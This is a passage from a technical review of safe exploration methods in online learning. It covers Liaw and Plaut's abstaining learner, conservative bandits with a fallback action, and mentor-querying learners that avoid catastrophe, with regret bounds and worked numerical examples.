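This is weaker than stage-wise safety. SafeOpt takes an action only after the action is proven safe, but this algorithm acts inside the trusted region until it has proof of harm. If r(x) = 1 − |x|, it gives a harmful dose to the first patient who falls in each cell beyond distance 1. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can make up for any given loss. This reasoning is more suitable when the loss is a broken machine than when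 it is a patient's death.

A stricter learner could use the certification rule to work outwards from the input 0. The first step would require knowing how far r(0) lies above zero, which the model does not specify. The learner also could not reach good inputs that lie beyond a range of harmful ones, and if such inputs kept arriving, its regret would grow in proportion to T.

### Regret and unfamiliar inputs

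The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The first term is the regret from learning inside the trusted region. It has the same exponent as the grid method for harmless problems, with extra logarithmic factors because the region grows. The second term is the reward the learner misses by abstaining outside the region.

For normally distributed inputs, the second term soon becomes negligible. For Cauchy inputs with scale 1, 4.6% of inputs lie outside the region in a million-round run and 2.3% in a trillion-round run. If acting on those inputs would always have earned 1, the learner misses about 46,000 in the million-round run. Liaw and Plaut prove in their second impossibility result that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in general.

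The bound is too loose to be very informative for runs of realistic length. With one measurement and a million rounds, its first term is about 1.9 million even without the factor L + σ² and other constants, while a learner that always abstains can lose at most a million. Without those factors, the term falls below the number of rounds, T, only when T exceeds about 24 million.

More measurements per patient make the algorithm less cautious. Suppose each patient has ten, each with a standard normal distribution, and r(x) = 1 − ‖x‖. In a million rounds, only about 16 pairs of patients should share a cube. The algorithm acts whenever it has no data on a cube, so it acts on almost every patient and loses about 2 each time. Always abstaining would have been far better. The theorem still holds because it concerns much longer runs, in which the cubes accumulate data.

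Liaw and Plaut's simulations use a single measurement and up to 500,000 rounds. They compare the algorithm with always acting, always abstaining and a grid version of UCB1 that ignores distance. They use two reward functions, r(x) = 1 and r(x) = 1 − |x|, and two input distributions, normal with variance 5 and Cauchy with scale 1.

The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. UCB1 did well in three but failed badly with Cauchy inputs and r(x) = 1 − |x|. The most distant of 500,000 Cauchy inputs has an even chance of lying more than 460,000 units from 0. Acting on an input at that distance would lose about three times as much as abstaining throughout, which loses about 140,000. With normal inputs, such extreme inputs are so rare that caution made little difference.

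These simulations illustrate the theory on functions that satisfy its assumptions. Liaw and Plaut did not compare their algorithm with other risk-sensitive methods, because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

### A fallback action with known slack

Another group of methods uses the reward from a default action to offset losses from experiments. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), the learner must at all times have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default action would have earned. A company testing new versions of its website could set α = 0.1 to limit its revenue loss to 10%.

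*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The learner picks the action that looks best under optimistic estimates, then uses a lower bound on its reward to check whether playing it could break the constraint. If so, the learner plays the default instead.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to its credit. If an untried action could earn as little as 0, trying it once may use up 0.45 of credit, or nine rounds' worth. If the action could earn −100, the learner needs about 2,000 rounds of the default before one trial. If losses have no limit, no amount of credit can guarantee that a trial is safe.

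This caution need not add much regret when losses are bounded. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) proves a regret bound with two terms. The first is the ordinary regret from learning, of order √T·log T, and the second is the regret added by caution, which does not grow with time. The second term is larger when α is small and smaller when the default is close to the best action.

A limit on total reward still allows one terrible round after many good ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) therefore applies the limit to the expected reward of each round. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) also requires safety in every round. Its algorithm combines a known safe action with exploratory ones, as LC-LUCB does, and has regret of order √T·log T. With the numbers above, the learner can mix in 5% of an untried action that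 could earn −0.5, but only 0.05% of one that could earn −100.

Liaw and Plaut note that these methods generally need bounded losses and a known amount of slack, which is the difference between the fallback's reward and the level the constraint requires. Their own model needs neither, but it requires a Lipschitz assumption, and its regret depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. Their fallback, abstaining, would not work in a conservative bandit because its reward is exactly 0, so the learner could not accumulate reward from it to offset losses from exploring. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) uses a lower bound on the default's reward to guarantee a minimum level of performance in every round.

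### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask for help does not have to cause harm to find out what is harmful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can query a mentor in any round, and the mentor then shows what they would do in that situation. The learner never sees a reward, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

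Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of all the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. A small average risk is not enough, because even a 0.01% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The paper defines regret as the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the learner's. It requires both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor to approach zero as runs get longer.

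To transfer what it learns, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation therefore increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor always chooses the best action, an ordinary Lipschitz condition gives the same bound with 2L in place of L.

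The algorithm uses a standard prediction method to predict what the mentor would do, and checks some of its predictions by querying the mentor at random. Before it follows a prediction, it finds the nearest earlier query in which the mentor took the same action. If that query is too far from the current input, the algorithm queries the mentor instead. The prediction method keeps wrong predictions rare, while the distance check limits the harm each one can do.

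In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues prove similar bounds for a more general method. The table gives both sets of bounds after a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Formula | n = 1 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, 2024 | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Queries, 2024 | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 | 530,000 |
| Regret, 2025 | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.03 | 0.32 |
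| Queries, 2025 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 | 316,000 |

With five measurements, the mentor may have to answer in about a third to half of all rounds, and the bound on the added risk of catastrophe is still around 30%. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

Both results also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, and the 2024 paper shows why. If the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 100,000 sections, and a coin flip determines which of two actions is right in each, then with L = 1 the wrong action adds a risk of at most 0.000005. A learner with 10,000 queries must guess in at least 90% of the sections. Over a million rounds, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 0.0000025 each, so its chance of survival is only about a third, while the mentor always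 survives. With a suitable number of sections for each T, the learner's chance of survival falls to zero as T grows, as long as the share of rounds with queries also goes to zero.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to problems where each action affects which situations come next. Regret now compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting point. It is at most T + 1 times the added risk, roughly because a learner that leaves the mentor's path can lose at most the reward of the whole run. With one measurement, this gives regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds. Earlier mentor methods with reward guarantees needed a finite number of situations, so that the learner could eventually ask about every one.

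Other researchers use help to repair mistakes. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid states they cannot leave without assistance, and to call for help if they enter one. This works when someone can undo the mistake, for example by picking up an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but it is no use after a fatal error.

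A learner with a mentor does not need to be given L, which Liaw and Plaut's algorithm requires. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the learner's regret can be near zero while it repeats the mentor's mistakes. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have a human supervisor, and they note that help may come too late when a system must act immediately.

### When distance does not track outcome

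Both approaches depend on nearby inputs having similar outcomes. Plaut and colleagues consider spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, size alone is a misleading measure of distance. They argue that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only the distance from a new input to its nearest earlier queries, not the encoding.

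This reply requires the person or program supplying the distances to already know that something changes at 3 mm in order to separate the two spots, which is the kind of fact the learner was supposed to find out. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

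If two inputs look far apart but have similar outcomes, the learner asks too many questions or abstains too often, but if they look close and have different outcomes, it may act confidently where it should not. In Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, a patient 2 units from the typical one falls well inside the trusted region. Under the theory, the loss there is at most 2 when L = 1. If the true response drops sharply at that point, the first act could lose a billion, and abandoning the cell afterwards would not undo the loss. The region's radius does not depend on L, so if the true L were 1,000, one act could lose almost 14,000 in a run of a million rounds.

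The 2024 paper proves that without local generalization, even a learner with a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if its share of queries goes to zero. This holds even when the mentor's policy is very simple. Suppose the mentor takes one action in a single hidden section out of 100,000 and another action everywhere else, and any deviation from the mentor's choice is fatal. With 10,000 queries, the learner has at most a 10% chance of finding the hidden section. About ten of a million random inputs fall in that section, and the learner fails if it takes the usual action on them. If it instead tries the unusual action in a section it has not asked about, it almost certainly fails too, because that section is almost certainly not the hidden one.
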